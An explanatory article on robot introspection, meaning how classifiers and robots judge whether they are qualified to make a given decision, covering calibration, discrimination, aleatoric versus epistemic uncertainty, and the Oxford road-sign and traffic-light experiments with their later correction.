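# Introspection in robots: how a machine assesses whether it is qualified to decide

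## What it means for a robot to assess its own qualification

Robot introspection is a robot's assessment of how qualified it is to make a decision at the moment it makes it. The decision might be a driverless car's choice to cross a junction or a household robot's to pick up a glass. Most robotics research aims to improve such decisions. Because some will still be wrong, introspection research looks for signs that a particular decision may be wrong, early enough to act on them. The term took on this meaning in 2013, when a group at the University of Oxford studied how the vision software of driverless cars behaves when it makes mistakes.

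In *Knowing When We Don't Know*, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues ran five detectors on one small window of a street image. The window showed a traffic light. Each detector had learned from examples to separate traffic lights from everything else on a street, which the field calls "background". All five wrongly labelled the window background. Three did so with high confidence, while the scores of the other two indicated considerable doubt.

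A car that acts only on the label will drive on as if there were no light, whichever detector it carries, but if it also uses the detector's uncertainty, it can slow down, gather more images or ask a person. The three confident detectors are wrong about this window, and nothing in their output marks it as a case they are badly placed to judge. The usual measures are precision, the share of reported traffic lights that are real, and recall, the share of real traffic lights that the detector reports. Neither reveals this second problem, because neither depends on how sure the detector was when it was wrong.

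The group named the missing ability introspective capacity. It tempers an overconfident answer by taking into account "how qualified the system is" to judge a single input, such as one image window. The qualification comes from prior experience, usually the training data. *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues, 2015), a longer journal version, ties the idea more closely to that experience by proposing that a classifier's uncertainty should grow with the distance between the new input and its training data.

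### Why robots keep meeting the unfamiliar

Robots often meet data that differs from the data they were trained on, a problem called distribution shift. A parked car looks different in rain and at dusk, a familiar object turns up from a new angle, or an object appears that belongs to none of the training classes. Much of machine learning theory assumes that training data and later data are independent draws from the same source, and Grimmett and colleagues start from the observation that robots routinely break this assumption. When it is broken, a detector's record on held-back test images may not be a fair guide to its performance on the road.

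Collecting more data helps, but the group doubted that any training set could represent everything a robot encounters over years of continuous operation. Roy, Posner and colleagues (2021) add in *From Machine Learning to Robotics* that a moving robot's own actions alter what its sensors record next, and that at any one time it sees only a small, local sample of what it will encounter over its lifetime. A detector can therefore do very well in tests and still be unqualified to interpret the next image.

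### From a score to an action

Many robots work as a chain in which sensors deliver raw data, perception turns the data into statements about the world, planning chooses an action, and control turns the action into motor commands. A classifier is part of perception. It assigns an input to one of several classes and gives each class a score between 0 and 1, which the planner treats as a probability. In a simple chain, the planner receives only the scores, so it cannot check them against the image.

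Grimmett and colleagues analyze the choice between "stop" and "go". Let *p* be the classifier's probability that something blocks the way, *c* the loss from driving into it, and *d* the loss from stopping for nothing. Going has an expected loss of *p* × *c*, and stopping has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *d*. Going therefore has the lower expected loss only when *p* is below *d* / (*c* + *d*). If the loss from a collision is 99 times the loss from a needless stop, for example, the car goes only if *p* is under 1%.

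This rule is cautious only if the detector's scores are well calibrated. If the detector misses a pedestrian but still puts *p* at 30%, the car stops. If it puts *p* at 0.01%, the car drives on, and would do so even if the planner treated a collision as ten times as bad, because that would only lower the threshold to about 0.1%. A cautious planner therefore can't make up for an overconfident detector. The right degree of caution also depends on the product. In automatic emergency braking, where a human is driving, the paper treats a needless stop as the worse error. The same doubt should lead to different actions in a self-driving car and in emergency braking, which is a good reason for self-assessment to produce a graded score and leave the threshold to the designer.

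The base system is the part of the robot whose decisions are being assessed. It may be a detector, a planner or a learned policy, which is a trained model that turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. The monitor assesses the base system while it runs. It can be a separate program or part of the base system, as with the two detectors whose own scores served as the warning. When the monitor finds the base system unqualified, the robot switches to a fallback, which is a safe action such as stopping, asking for help or handing over control.

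Monitors can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm is a warning when the base system would have succeeded, and a missed failure is a failure of the base system without a warning. Always warning eliminates missed failures and never warning eliminates false alarms, so a claim about one rate means little without the other. The Oxford group encountered this trade-off immediately, since the detectors that assigned high uncertainty to their errors also assigned it to many correct answers.

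How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does in response. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) cites a system that turns written mathematics problems into equations and passes suspect cases to a stronger language model. Only about 49% of its warnings pointed to real errors, yet the whole system reached about 88% accuracy. A false alarm there only leads to an unnecessary second opinion from another model. The same rate of false alarms would be dangerous in a car that brakes on a motorway at every warning.

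### One idea under several names

Researchers have studied how robots assess their own qualification in different ways and under different names. Norton, Admoni and colleagues call it proficiency self-assessment in *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams*. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) call it machine self-confidence in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, and Basich, Witwicki and colleagues (2020) call it competence awareness in *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems*. The terms differ mainly in what the system assesses and when.

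| Name | What the system assesses | When |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection (Grimmett and colleagues) | How qualified it is to judge one input | At each judgement |
| Proficiency self-assessment (Norton and colleagues) | How well it can perform a task in a given context and environment | Before, during or after the task |
| Machine self-confidence (Israelsen and colleagues) | Its knowledge of the world and itself, and its ability to reason about and carry out tasks | Before, during or after the task |
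| Competence awareness (Basich and colleagues) | Its proficiency at each level of autonomy, given the human help available | In each situation, with updates from experience |
| Metacognition (Shakarian) | Its own perception, learning, reasoning and planning | While those processes run |

The main distinction is between assessing a single judgement and assessing a whole task. A robot may recognise every object on a table and still be too slow or too weak to clear it. Competence is the ability to complete a stated task in stated conditions to a stated standard, which a score on an image cannot establish. Task-level assessment also differs from explaining decisions. Israelsen and colleagues point out that explanation methods usually assume the machine can do the job, so they do not help it decide whether to accept it.

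*Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020) defines the terms differently. Introspection tells a robot what it can accomplish, and self-assessment estimates how likely it is to succeed at a given task. A rescue robot would use introspection to know that it can open doors and drive over rubble, and self-assessment to estimate how likely it is to get into a particular collapsed building. The Oxford usage does not follow this distinction, because it concerns fitness for the judgement at hand rather than a general list of abilities. This report uses "introspection" in the Oxford sense, extended from classifiers to any decision a robot makes.

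Frasca and colleagues also separate assessment before a task, which helps decide who should do it, from assessment during the task, which can trigger a change of plan, and assessment afterwards, which corrects the robot's estimates for next time. Skill at one does not guarantee skill at the others. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight widely used multimodal models, which take images as well as text, each carry out 100 simulated household tasks and report on themselves throughout. As a task went on, the models' forecasts of the final result became more accurate, but their reports of current progress became less accurate, and late in the task they overstated completion by 10.6 to 22 percentage points. One model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress, then lost the mop to a simulated slip and reported "no change", with 99% confidence both times. Confidence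 was a poor guide to accuracy, though it still tended to be higher when reports were correct.

Some research on robot introspection does not deal with assessing qualification. In *Intrinsic Robotic Introspection*, Pitsillos, Pore and colleagues (2020) use the word for a robot that observes its own internal states. They compressed the activity inside a simulated robot's neural network into a short list of numbers and gave the list to the component that chooses the next movement. In one variant, training reached 80% success after about 700 attempts instead of 2,000. This is useful for faster learning, but the robot never estimates whether it is fit to decide.

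*iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) defines agentic introspection as an agent's inspection of the representations in its own planning process before it commits to code. The robot consults a written description of its body and software, including what is not known about them. According to one entry, a successful gripper command shows only that the fingers moved as ordered, because the robot has no sensor to confirm that it is still holding the object. A coding agent built a working pick-and-place program in about 50 minutes with the description, but ran out of its allotted 110 minutes without it. This comparison shows that self-description helps a robot act, but it covered only one simulated task, which the robot was able to do. It does not show how reliably the robot would turn down a task it could not do.

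Because these terms are used so loosely, a reader can't tell much about a system from its label. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 text on language models that carry out multi-step tasks, proposes a better way to check claims of metacognition, using three questions: what exactly does the system monitor, how does anyone know, and does the result change what the system does next? These questions also apply to robots.

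### The human model, and its limits

The vocabulary comes from psychology, where metacognition means monitoring and controlling one's own thinking. Shakarian draws on a standard account that divides the mind into an object level, which perceives, reasons and plans, and a meta level, which monitors it. The base system corresponds to the object level and the monitor to the meta level. People monitor their thinking partly through quick cues that come without reasons. The feeling of knowing is the sense that one can find an answer before having done so, and it helps people choose between searching memory and working the problem out. The feeling of rightness is the sense of whether an answer one has reached is correct. Similarly, a program trained to detect another program's errors can signal that something is wrong without being able to identify what.

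*Robots thinking fast and slow* (Posner, 2020) extended the analogy using dual process theory, which Daniel Kahneman made popular and which divides human thought into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2. Posner, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, saw functional parallels in robots. A trained neural network maps an input to a response in a short, fixed time, much like intuition. Planning and search take longer but cope better with variation in the task. Metacognition could link the two. A robot would reach for a familiar mug by trained reflex, and switch to deliberate planning when its monitor detected that the reflex was unsuited to the situation.

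This is a research proposal, as its supporters say. Roy and colleagues, including Posner, call the division into two systems a significant oversimplification and leave open whether metacognition can bridge them. They also concluded in 2021 that many attempts had brought robotics no closer to a practicable way for robots to know when they do not know. Five years later, Shakarian finds the most progress in detecting errors and very little work on control, which would decide when to spend more effort. Fast components, slow components and monitors exist, but the rule for handing over between fast and slow is largely missing.

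Saying that a robot assesses its own qualification makes no claim about whether it is aware. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts* (Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues, 2025), a review of 36 metacognitive computer architectures, counts a system as metacognitive if it uses models of itself in its interaction with itself. The paper uses "experiences" to mean information about a system's own states that the system can inspect, and sets aside whether having them feels like anything. Its example is a system that holds the statement "the food is spicy" and plans to add yoghurt without tasting anything.

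The 2013 definition is even easier to meet, because a classifier's output probabilities are enough. Engineers got the idea from human feelings, but that likeness is not evidence that a given monitor works. Showing that it works requires counting its false alarms and missed failures.

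## How introspection differs from uncertainty estimation

An uncertainty estimate describes how widely a system's belief is spread over the possible answers, given its model. For an input *x*, a classifier with model *m* outputs *p*(*y* | *x*, *m*), the probability of each answer *y* assuming that *m* describes the world well. Introspection examines that assumption by assessing whether *m*, together with its training data and sensors, is fit to judge *x*.

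Introspection and uncertainty estimation often agree, because a system that is unqualified to decide may also give uncertain answers. But a system can be very uncertain even when it is fully qualified, or almost certain when it is not. Its confidence can even match its average accuracy while providing no information about the particular case.

### A coin, a road sign and a constant 90%

Grimmett and colleagues express uncertainty as normalised entropy. For two possible answers with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). The result is 0 if one answer is certain and 1 if both are equally likely.

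A robot that gives a fair coin a 50% probability of landing heads is fully qualified to make that prediction, even though the prediction's entropy is 1, the highest possible. The coin does land heads half the time, so watching more tosses would not improve the prediction. Being qualified to estimate the odds does not mean the robot would be wise to bet on the outcome. Researchers call uncertainty that comes from chance in the world aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, describes it as the uncertainty that someone who knew the true probabilities perfectly would still face.

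The opposite case comes from an experiment with road signs. Grimmett and colleagues trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that ban lorries, using 200 pictures of each. All seven scored perfectly on 400 further pictures. The group then tested them on five other kinds of sign, including "roadworks" and "keep left", and repeated the training and testing 40 times for each kind. One classifier, LogitBoost, which adds up the votes of many simple rules, had a mean entropy between 0.008 and 0.059 on the new signs. An entropy of 0.02 corresponds to about 99.8% confidence in one of the two answers, and both answers were wrong. (For classifiers based on Gaussian processes, the means lay between 0.54 and 0.93.)

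LogitBoost's output leaves out epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. The coin predictor has no epistemic uncertainty because it has the true probabilities, but the sign classifier should have a lot when given a roadworks sign, because nothing in its training is relevant to that sign.

A pedestrian detector that is right 90% of the time and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Its designer can use the score to predict that about 100 of every 1,000 decisions will be wrong, but not which ones. Because every decision gets the same score, any confidence threshold would either accept them all or refuse them all, so the designer has no basis for refusing a particular image. The detector lacks discrimination, which is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

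### Telling chance from ignorance

A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Suppose two models, trained on the same data, estimate the probability that a shape is a pedestrian. If both give 50%, both rate the evidence as balanced. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the uncertainty comes from a disagreement between the models that the training data does not resolve.

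The standard measure separates these cases by splitting the total:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the models + disagreement between the models

The first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part, known in information theory as mutual information. Both pairs of models have a total uncertainty of 1, which is all aleatoric for the pair that agrees on 50% and all epistemic for the pair that disagrees.

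Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, give examples from robot vision. A network trained only on outdoor scenes has epistemic uncertainty about an indoor image. So does a program that estimates depth by comparing two camera views, when an object has no texture to match. Two similar-looking kinds of flower, or a deeply shadowed part of the scene, cause aleatoric uncertainty.

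The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty can move. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that even a coin toss becomes more predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. *JUCAL* notes that measuring additional features can reduce uncertainty that had looked irreducible. *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) likewise makes the classification depend on the task and the modelling assumptions. This matters more for a robot than for a program that sorts stored photographs, because a robot can drive closer or switch on a lamp. The uncertainty caused by the shadow is irreducible given a single image, but reducible if the robot can gather more information.

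### Measuring discrimination

The following table contains ten invented decisions, sorted by confidence. Seven are right and three are wrong.

| Decision | Confidence | Outcome | Error rate if the robot accepts this decision and all those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | Right | 0% |
| 2 | 95% | Right | 0% |
| 3 | 93% | Right | 0% |
| 4 | 90% | Wrong | 25% |
| 5 | 86% | Right | 20% |
| 6 | 80% | Right | 17% |
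| 7 | 74% | Right | 14% |
| 8 | 66% | Wrong | 25% |
| 9 | 60% | Right | 22% |
| 10 | 55% | Wrong | 30% |

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, sums up the ranking in one number. To draw the curve, an evaluator lowers the acceptance threshold step by step and plots the share of right decisions accepted against the share of wrong decisions accepted. At a threshold of 70%, for example, the robot accepts six of the seven right decisions and one of the three wrong ones. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one.

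The seven right decisions and three errors form 7 × 3 = 21 such pairs. Three right decisions rank above the error at 90%, six above the error at 66% and all seven above the error at 55%. The AUC is therefore 16/21, or about 0.76. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The detector that always reports 90% has an AUC of 0.5, the same as guesswork, because every pair is a tie, which counts as half.

The right-hand column plots the same ranking as error rate against the share of cases accepted. If the robot accepts every case, 30% of its decisions are wrong. If it refuses the three least confident, the rate falls to 14%. A perfect ranking would keep the rate at zero for the first seven cases accepted, while a useless one would leave it near 30% throughout. The fourth most confident decision is wrong, so a robot that must avoid all errors can accept only three cases in ten, a limit the AUC doesn't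 show.

Better calibration would not solve that problem. The average confidence in the table is about 80%, but only 70% of the decisions are right. Lowering every score by ten points would make average confidence roughly match accuracy, but the order, the AUC and the error rates would not change. A robot needs calibration so that its planner can weigh probabilities against consequences, and discrimination so that refusing low-confidence decisions reduces errors.

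In a later correction to their journal paper, Grimmett and colleagues showed how much it matters whether a classifier is confident when it is wrong. They simulated two classifiers that were each wrong 25% of the time. One was equally likely to be wrong at every level of confidence, while the other made mistakes only when its score was near 50%. They then raised the penalty for missing an obstacle from 1 to 10 million times the penalty for a needless stop. The total penalty for the classifier that erred only near 50% levelled off, at worst, at the penalty for stopping needlessly on every clear road. The classifier with evenly spread mistakes kept making catastrophic ones. None of the seven real classifiers did as well as the simulated one that erred only near 50%.

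### Where researchers draw the line

The Oxford group treats introspection as a quality that an uncertainty estimate can have. A classifier is introspective if it is confident when right and uncertain when wrong. A well-made uncertainty estimate meets this standard, but the constant-90% detector does not. The group admits that some cases are hard to judge. A classifier that is uncertain about everything is perhaps introspective but not very useful, and one that makes no mistakes in a test provides no evidence of whether it is introspective.

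Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, share the Oxford group's aim but use a separate predictor that estimates from the camera image alone whether the vision system is about to fail. They reason that it can be easy to recognise that an image is difficult even when the system cannot find the right answer for it. On a drone that flew through forest, they compared this predictor with the vision system's own uncertainty, measured as the average variance of its depth estimates. When they plotted error against the share of images accepted, the separate predictor did better for all three depth systems they tried. For the least reliable of the three, the system's own uncertainty was hardly better than chance.

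This is good evidence against trusting an unreliable system's estimate of its own reliability. It doesn't show that separate predictors beat uncertainty estimates in general, because average depth variance is only one such estimate, and a fairly crude one. Daftry and colleagues expect a combination of the two to work best.

Gurău, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *Learn from experience*, predict a pedestrian detector's performance from its past record at the same place. They call this a "favorable alternative" to the detector's own uncertainty, but they did not compare the two. They explain that a comparison would be difficult because their method judges a whole image, whereas the detector's uncertainty applies to each box it draws around a possible pedestrian. Using only the boxes with high scores would favour letting the car drive itself. Including the boxes with low scores would fill the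 past record with false detections and favour handing over to the driver. The advantage is still plausible, since a detector can be consistently wrong about the same bicycle rack.

Rabiee and Biswas use introspection to produce uncertainty estimates. Formulas for the uncertainty of a vision algorithm often assume, for instance, that the algorithm has matched every point in one image to the correct point in the next. When some matches are wrong, these formulas underestimate the error. Their method instead learns from the robot's own data how large the errors are for different kinds of input. It outputs a full distribution of errors, which a planner can use more flexibly than a warning that the system will fail.

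Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman's review of methods for driverless cars, *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, treats uncertainty as one of several bases for introspection. It sorts monitors into four groups by what they use: confidence or uncertainty, estimates of a performance measure, inconsistencies between sensors or algorithms, and past experience. A monitor may take its input from the raw sensor data, the network's intermediate results, the network's final output or a mixture of these.

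Much of this dispute is over whether to call a good uncertainty estimate introspection or only an input to it, which makes no difference to a robot at a junction. The practical question is which signal best separates the decisions a system will get right from those it will get wrong. Researchers can answer that for any given robot by scoring the rival signals on the same decisions. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) supports this approach, advising researchers to assume that a model's uncertainty and its performance are separate, and to build trust by checking predictions against outside evidence.

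### Is introspection only epistemic uncertainty done well?

A sceptic might object that introspection is just uncertainty estimation under a new name, because a system that accurately measured its own ignorance would already detect when it was unqualified. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) similarly argues that models will truly "know when they do not know" once they represent second-order uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about their own probabilities. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, states that detecting inputs unlike the training data requires accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty.

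This view accounts for the coin, where epistemic uncertainty is zero, and for the unfamiliar road sign, where it should be high. It also fits the Oxford group's proposal that uncertainty should grow with distance from the training data, and it is a nearly accurate description of what that group set out to build.

Epistemic uncertainty is a less successful guide to which cases a robot should refuse. An image of a shadowed road may resemble thousands in the training data and still be too dark to judge. Daftry and colleagues want their predictor to catch such familiar but difficult cases, and Rabiee and Biswas note that methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs miss them. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of epistemic uncertainty estimates, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) add that total uncertainty is more useful than the epistemic part alone for choosing which predictions to withhold.

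Uncertainty estimates can also fail to flag unfamiliar inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, consider a classifier that knows only cars and trucks and receives a picture of a dog. Its uncertainty concerns which of the two labels fits, and the dog may share the features that separate trucks from cars, so the classifier may confidently call it a truck. With unlimited pictures of cars and trucks, the classifier's epistemic uncertainty about its own parameters would fall to zero, but it could still be shown a dog. In a small experiment with three classes, more training data made such an estimate worse at detecting unfamiliar objects. Across 14 image classifiers, uncertainty thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

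Measuring distance from the training data does not reliably detect new classes. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a distance-based score had an AUC of 0.537, barely above chance. The training task had not required the features that distinguish dogs from cats. Grimmett and colleagues had already acknowledged that a new class is not guaranteed to lie far from the old ones. In their test, the classifiers were most confident about the 70 km/h sign, which the researchers attributed to its resemblance to the sign that bans lorries.

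The labels for the two kinds of uncertainty are also unreliable in practice. *Position* (2026), a separate paper on how to represent uncertainty, cites 2024 experiments in which measures labelled aleatoric detected foreign inputs better than those labelled epistemic.

### Errors that every model shares

Epistemic estimates usually come from disagreement among models, so they don't reflect errors that all the models share. Suppose a wall is 10 metres away, the measurements contain no noise, and every model in a group puts the wall at 7 metres. The models agree perfectly, so the epistemic estimate is zero. If the models also learn to estimate noise, their noise estimate will include the 3-metre error as a variance of 9 square metres, even though the measurements contain no noise.

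Jiménez and colleagues produced this effect with a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The ensemble had to learn a curve that was hard to follow on the left and noisy on the right. On the left, where there was almost no noise, the ensemble failed to fit the curve and overestimated the noise, yet its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low.

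Jiménez and colleagues distinguish five sources of epistemic uncertainty. The true answer may lie outside the set of models under consideration, or training may systematically favour the wrong model within that set. A different sample of data or a different random start would have produced a different model. Conditions may also have changed since training. A deep ensemble varies only the random start. When the researchers trained 200 networks on 20 fresh samples of data, the spread was wider than the estimate from an ordinary ensemble of ten. They advise engineers to treat epistemic estimates in safety-critical systems as lower bounds and to check separately for systematic error.

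*Can we trust our models?* (2026) argues for a less pessimistic conclusion, that a model's second-order uncertainty can be trustworthy locally if it is itself calibrated. But it also proves that a model calibrated this way cannot encode its bias in the spread of its predictions, so the central problem remains. Jiménez and colleagues note that a second model trained to predict the first one's errors does withstand such bias, though it has to be trained and maintained. This justifies the separate predictors of Daftry and colleagues more firmly than the drone results alone.

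The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes is also a problem. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disproves it with another coin example. All the training data comes from one place, where the labels are fair coin flips. The system must then predict a label at a second place, where the label equals a hidden bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The training data contains no information about the hidden bit, so the uncertainty stays at one bit however many training samples there are, although a single observation at the second place would remove it.

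A robot that has driven only by day could be in a similar position at dusk, when even much more daytime driving may teach it nothing relevant. Young also shows that disagreement in an ensemble can be a poor measure of this ignorance. Under some kinds of training, the disagreement falls to zero while the true uncertainty does not change. In the case closest to an ordinary deep ensemble, the disagreement depends on the random starting values and on a setting the engineer chose, so it can be too high or too low. It would be useful for a monitor to report what kind of data is missing, which cannot be determined from the number of training examples.

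### Sensor faults and planner limits

A sceptic of these findings can define epistemic uncertainty to include everything a system is ignorant of, such as shared errors and changed conditions. Introspection may then count as epistemic uncertainty, but only by definition, and an engineer can no longer use the claim to decide which number to compute. The broader definition also fits some failures badly.

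If a camera freezes and keeps sending its last clear picture of an empty road, an excellent network would correctly report low uncertainty, because the picture is sharp and familiar. The robot is still unqualified to judge the road, because the picture no longer shows what is ahead. To detect this, it needs evidence from outside the picture, such as a clock or a second sensor whose readings conflict with the image. Yatbaz and colleagues would call this ordinary fault detection, since they reserve "introspection" for errors that arise in neural networks. The distinction helps to organise engineering work, but a decision based on a frozen image is as unsafe as one based on a misread image.

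Planning can fail even when perception and sensors are sound. Israelsen and colleagues describe robots that choose actions by working out the likely results of each. An exhaustive search is guaranteed to find the best plan but takes too long in large problems, so robots rely on approximate methods that explore only some possibilities. A delivery robot might have a perfect map and exact probabilities for every delay, and still choose a poor route because it had one second to plan. More time to compute might help this robot, though more knowledge of the world would not. Israelsen and colleagues therefore include the quality of the planning algorithm as a separate factor in their measure of machine self-confidence.

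## Classifiers that average over many models

LogitBoost made almost certain predictions about road signs it had never been trained on, while the classifiers based on Gaussian processes made far less certain ones. Grimmett and colleagues attribute the difference to LogitBoost keeping only the model that best fits the training data, whereas a Gaussian process classifier averages the predictions of all the models that are plausible given the data.

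### One model or all of them

To tell stop signs from signs that ban lorries, a program first represents each picture as a point, using a list of numbers called features. A model is a boundary between the two groups of points, with a rule for turning a point's position into a probability. When the groups are far apart, many boundaries separate them perfectly.

Ordinary training picks one of these models, *m̂*, and relies on it for every new input *x*:

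*p*(*y* | data, *x*) ≈ *p*(*y* | *m̂*, *x*)

The alternative weights each model *m* by its probability given the training data, then adds up the predictions of the whole family:

*p*(*y* | data, *x*) ≈ Σ *p*(*y* | *m*, *x*) × *p*(*m* | data)

Suppose four boundaries fit the data equally well. For a picture that resembles many training pictures of stop signs, they give probabilities of 98%, 97%, 99% and 96% that it shows a stop sign, for an average of 97.5%. For a picture far from both groups, where the boundaries diverge, they give 99%, 85%, 20% and 4%. The average is 52%, whereas a system that had kept only the first boundary would report 99%.

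The general form of normalised entropy, for *k* classes, is

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ logₖ *p*ᵢ

Taking logarithms to base *k* makes the maximum 1 for any number of classes. In the example, the entropy of the average rises from 0.17 for the familiar picture to nearly 1 for the unfamiliar one. The single boundary's entropy for the unfamiliar picture is only 0.08.

### How a Gaussian process does the averaging

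Real families contain infinitely many models, so a program can't list them. A Gaussian process handles them all at once by treating the model as an unknown function that gives every input a hidden score, high for one class and low for the other. A formula called a kernel fixes how closely the scores of two inputs are tied. The most common kernel makes the tie depend on the distance *d* between their features:

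exp(−*d*² / 2*ℓ*²)

Training adjusts the length scale *ℓ*. The tie has a strength of 0.61 at a distance of one length scale and falls to 0.01 at three.

To classify a new input, the classifier first uses the training labels to compute a bell curve over the scores the input could have. The bell curve is narrow if the input lies near training examples and wide if it lies far from all of them, because distant examples barely constrain the score. The classifier then converts every possible score into a probability, using an S-shaped curve, and averages the probabilities.

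If the S-curve is the cumulative normal distribution Φ, the average simplifies to Φ(*μ* / √(1 + *σ*²)), where *μ* is the mean of the bell curve and *σ*² is its variance. A mean score of 2 gives 98% with no variance and 74% with a variance of 9.

A support vector machine ignores the variance. It chooses the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, then fits an S-curve that converts a signed distance from that boundary into a probability. LogitBoost combines hundreds of simple rules into one boundary, so the rules are not rival explanations of the data. A random forest comes closer to averaging because it trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and reports the share of trees that vote for each class.

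### The road-sign test

In the 2013 version of the experiment, Grimmett and colleagues compared five classifiers. The classifiers performed about equally well by the usual measures, with F1 scores between 0.982 and 0.997 on held-back pictures of the two training signs. The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number with a maximum of 1. The group then retrained the classifiers on all 800 pictures and tested them on five other kinds of sign, repeating the procedure ten times with fresh samples. The following table gives the results for one of the unseen signs. The last column converts each mean entropy into the corresponding confidence.

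| Classifier | F1 on the two training signs | Mean normalised entropy on an unseen sign | Corresponding confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear Gaussian process | 0.995 | 0.504 | 89% |
| Non-linear support vector machine | 0.997 | 0.313 | 94% |
| Linear Gaussian process | 0.995 | 0.245 | 96% |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.995 | 0.106 | 99% |
| LogitBoost | 0.982 | 0.015 | 99.9% |

The order doesn't fully support the theory. The linear Gaussian process averages over models, yet it was more confident than the non-linear support vector machine, which uses only one. The same happened with two of the other four signs. The choice of kernel evidently matters too. A linear kernel allows only straight boundaries. With one, the mean score and its spread grow together far from the data, so the probability levels off instead of returning to 50%.

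A fairer test compares classifiers with the same kernel. The Gaussian process was more uncertain than the support vector machine for all five signs with both the linear and the non-linear kernel, though in one case the difference was only 0.259 to 0.255. When the test was repeated with 40 rounds for the journal version, the Gaussian process was again more uncertain in every same-kernel comparison. This time the linear Gaussian process was also more uncertain than the non-linear support vector machine for every sign. Averaging therefore consistently increases uncertainty, but the size of the increase depends on the kernel and the details of training.

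Even the best result in the table is modest. An entropy of 0.504 corresponds to 89% confidence in one of two answers, both of which are wrong, even though it is about halfway between certainty and complete doubt on the entropy scale.

The non-linear support vector machine's entropies hardly varied between pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.012. When a picture is far from all training examples, the terms that depend on distance shrink toward zero and leave a constant, so the machine assigns nearly the same probability to anything unfamiliar. That constant comes from the fit to the training signs and doesn't measure how unfamiliar the picture is.

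### Traffic lights, pedestrians and cars

More often, a robot has to find one kind of object among everything else. For their journal paper, Grimmett and colleagues trained seven classifiers on three such tasks, adding a random forest and the informative vector machine, a faster version of the Gaussian process. They kept the training sets small, partly so that confident mistakes, which are normally rare, would happen often enough to study.

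| Task | Training examples (object / background) | Test examples (object / background) | Range of F1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic lights in Paris | 250 / 500 | 1,000 / 2,500 | 0.938 to 0.956 |
| Pedestrians | 250 / 500 | 8,000 / 16,000 | 0.744 to 0.914 |
| Cars in a German city | 200 / 500 | 2,000 / 5,000 | 0.682 to 0.790 |

The support vector machines and LogitBoost were generally more confident than the Gaussian processes, whether they were right or wrong. A robot that accepts only confident answers from a Gaussian process would avoid more of the errors, but it would also have to slow down or ask for help on many images that the classifier had judged correctly.

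The random forest was the extreme case. Its probabilities were rarely far from 50%, so nearly all its predictions were uncertain, whether right or wrong. It also had the lowest F1 score in the pedestrian and car tests.

### The stop-or-go rule

The group tested whether these differences would matter on a road by passing the probabilities to a planner that chooses between stop and go by the expected-loss rule described earlier. If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a miss (driving into an obstacle) has a loss of *c*, the planner should go only if the probability of an obstacle, *p*, is below 1 / (1 + *c*). The group raised *c* from 1 to 10 million and added up the losses from each classifier's decisions. It advises designers to set *c* to the true relative loss and accept the resulting behaviour, rather than adjust *c* until the robot behaves as they want.

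In the original results, the costs of the support vector machines rose steeply as *c* grew. The paper concluded that classifiers that average over models make better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents. The group later withdrew much of this conclusion in a correction.

### The correction

The group had found a fault in the step that turned the support vector machines' scores into probabilities. Because of the limits set for that calculation, it never produced a probability between about one in a million and 0.0025. Some probabilities that should have fallen in this range came out below one in a million.

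If missing an obstacle has a loss of 1,000 and a needless stop has a loss of 1, the planner should go only if *p* is below 1/1,001, or about 0.001. An output of 0.002 should mean stop, since going has an expected loss of 2, and stopping just under 1. If the fault moves that output below one in a million, the expected loss of going appears to be less than 0.001, so the planner goes and incurs a loss of 1,000 if there is an obstacle.

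A higher penalty would not have helped much. With an output of 0.002, the planner should stop once *c* exceeds 499, but with the faulty output it would keep going until *c* reached about a million. Between those values, the errors attributed to the support vector machines in the original experiment came partly from a programming choice.

After the repair, the non-linear support vector machine improved most. On traffic lights, the linear one still had higher costs than every classifier except LogitBoost, and both support vector machines still made bad decisions about pedestrians. Additional runs also showed that the linear Gaussian process made catastrophic decisions in the car test. Grimmett and colleagues now concluded that no real classifier consistently avoided catastrophic decisions in all three data sets. The random forest avoided high-cost errors only because it was uncertain about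 everything.

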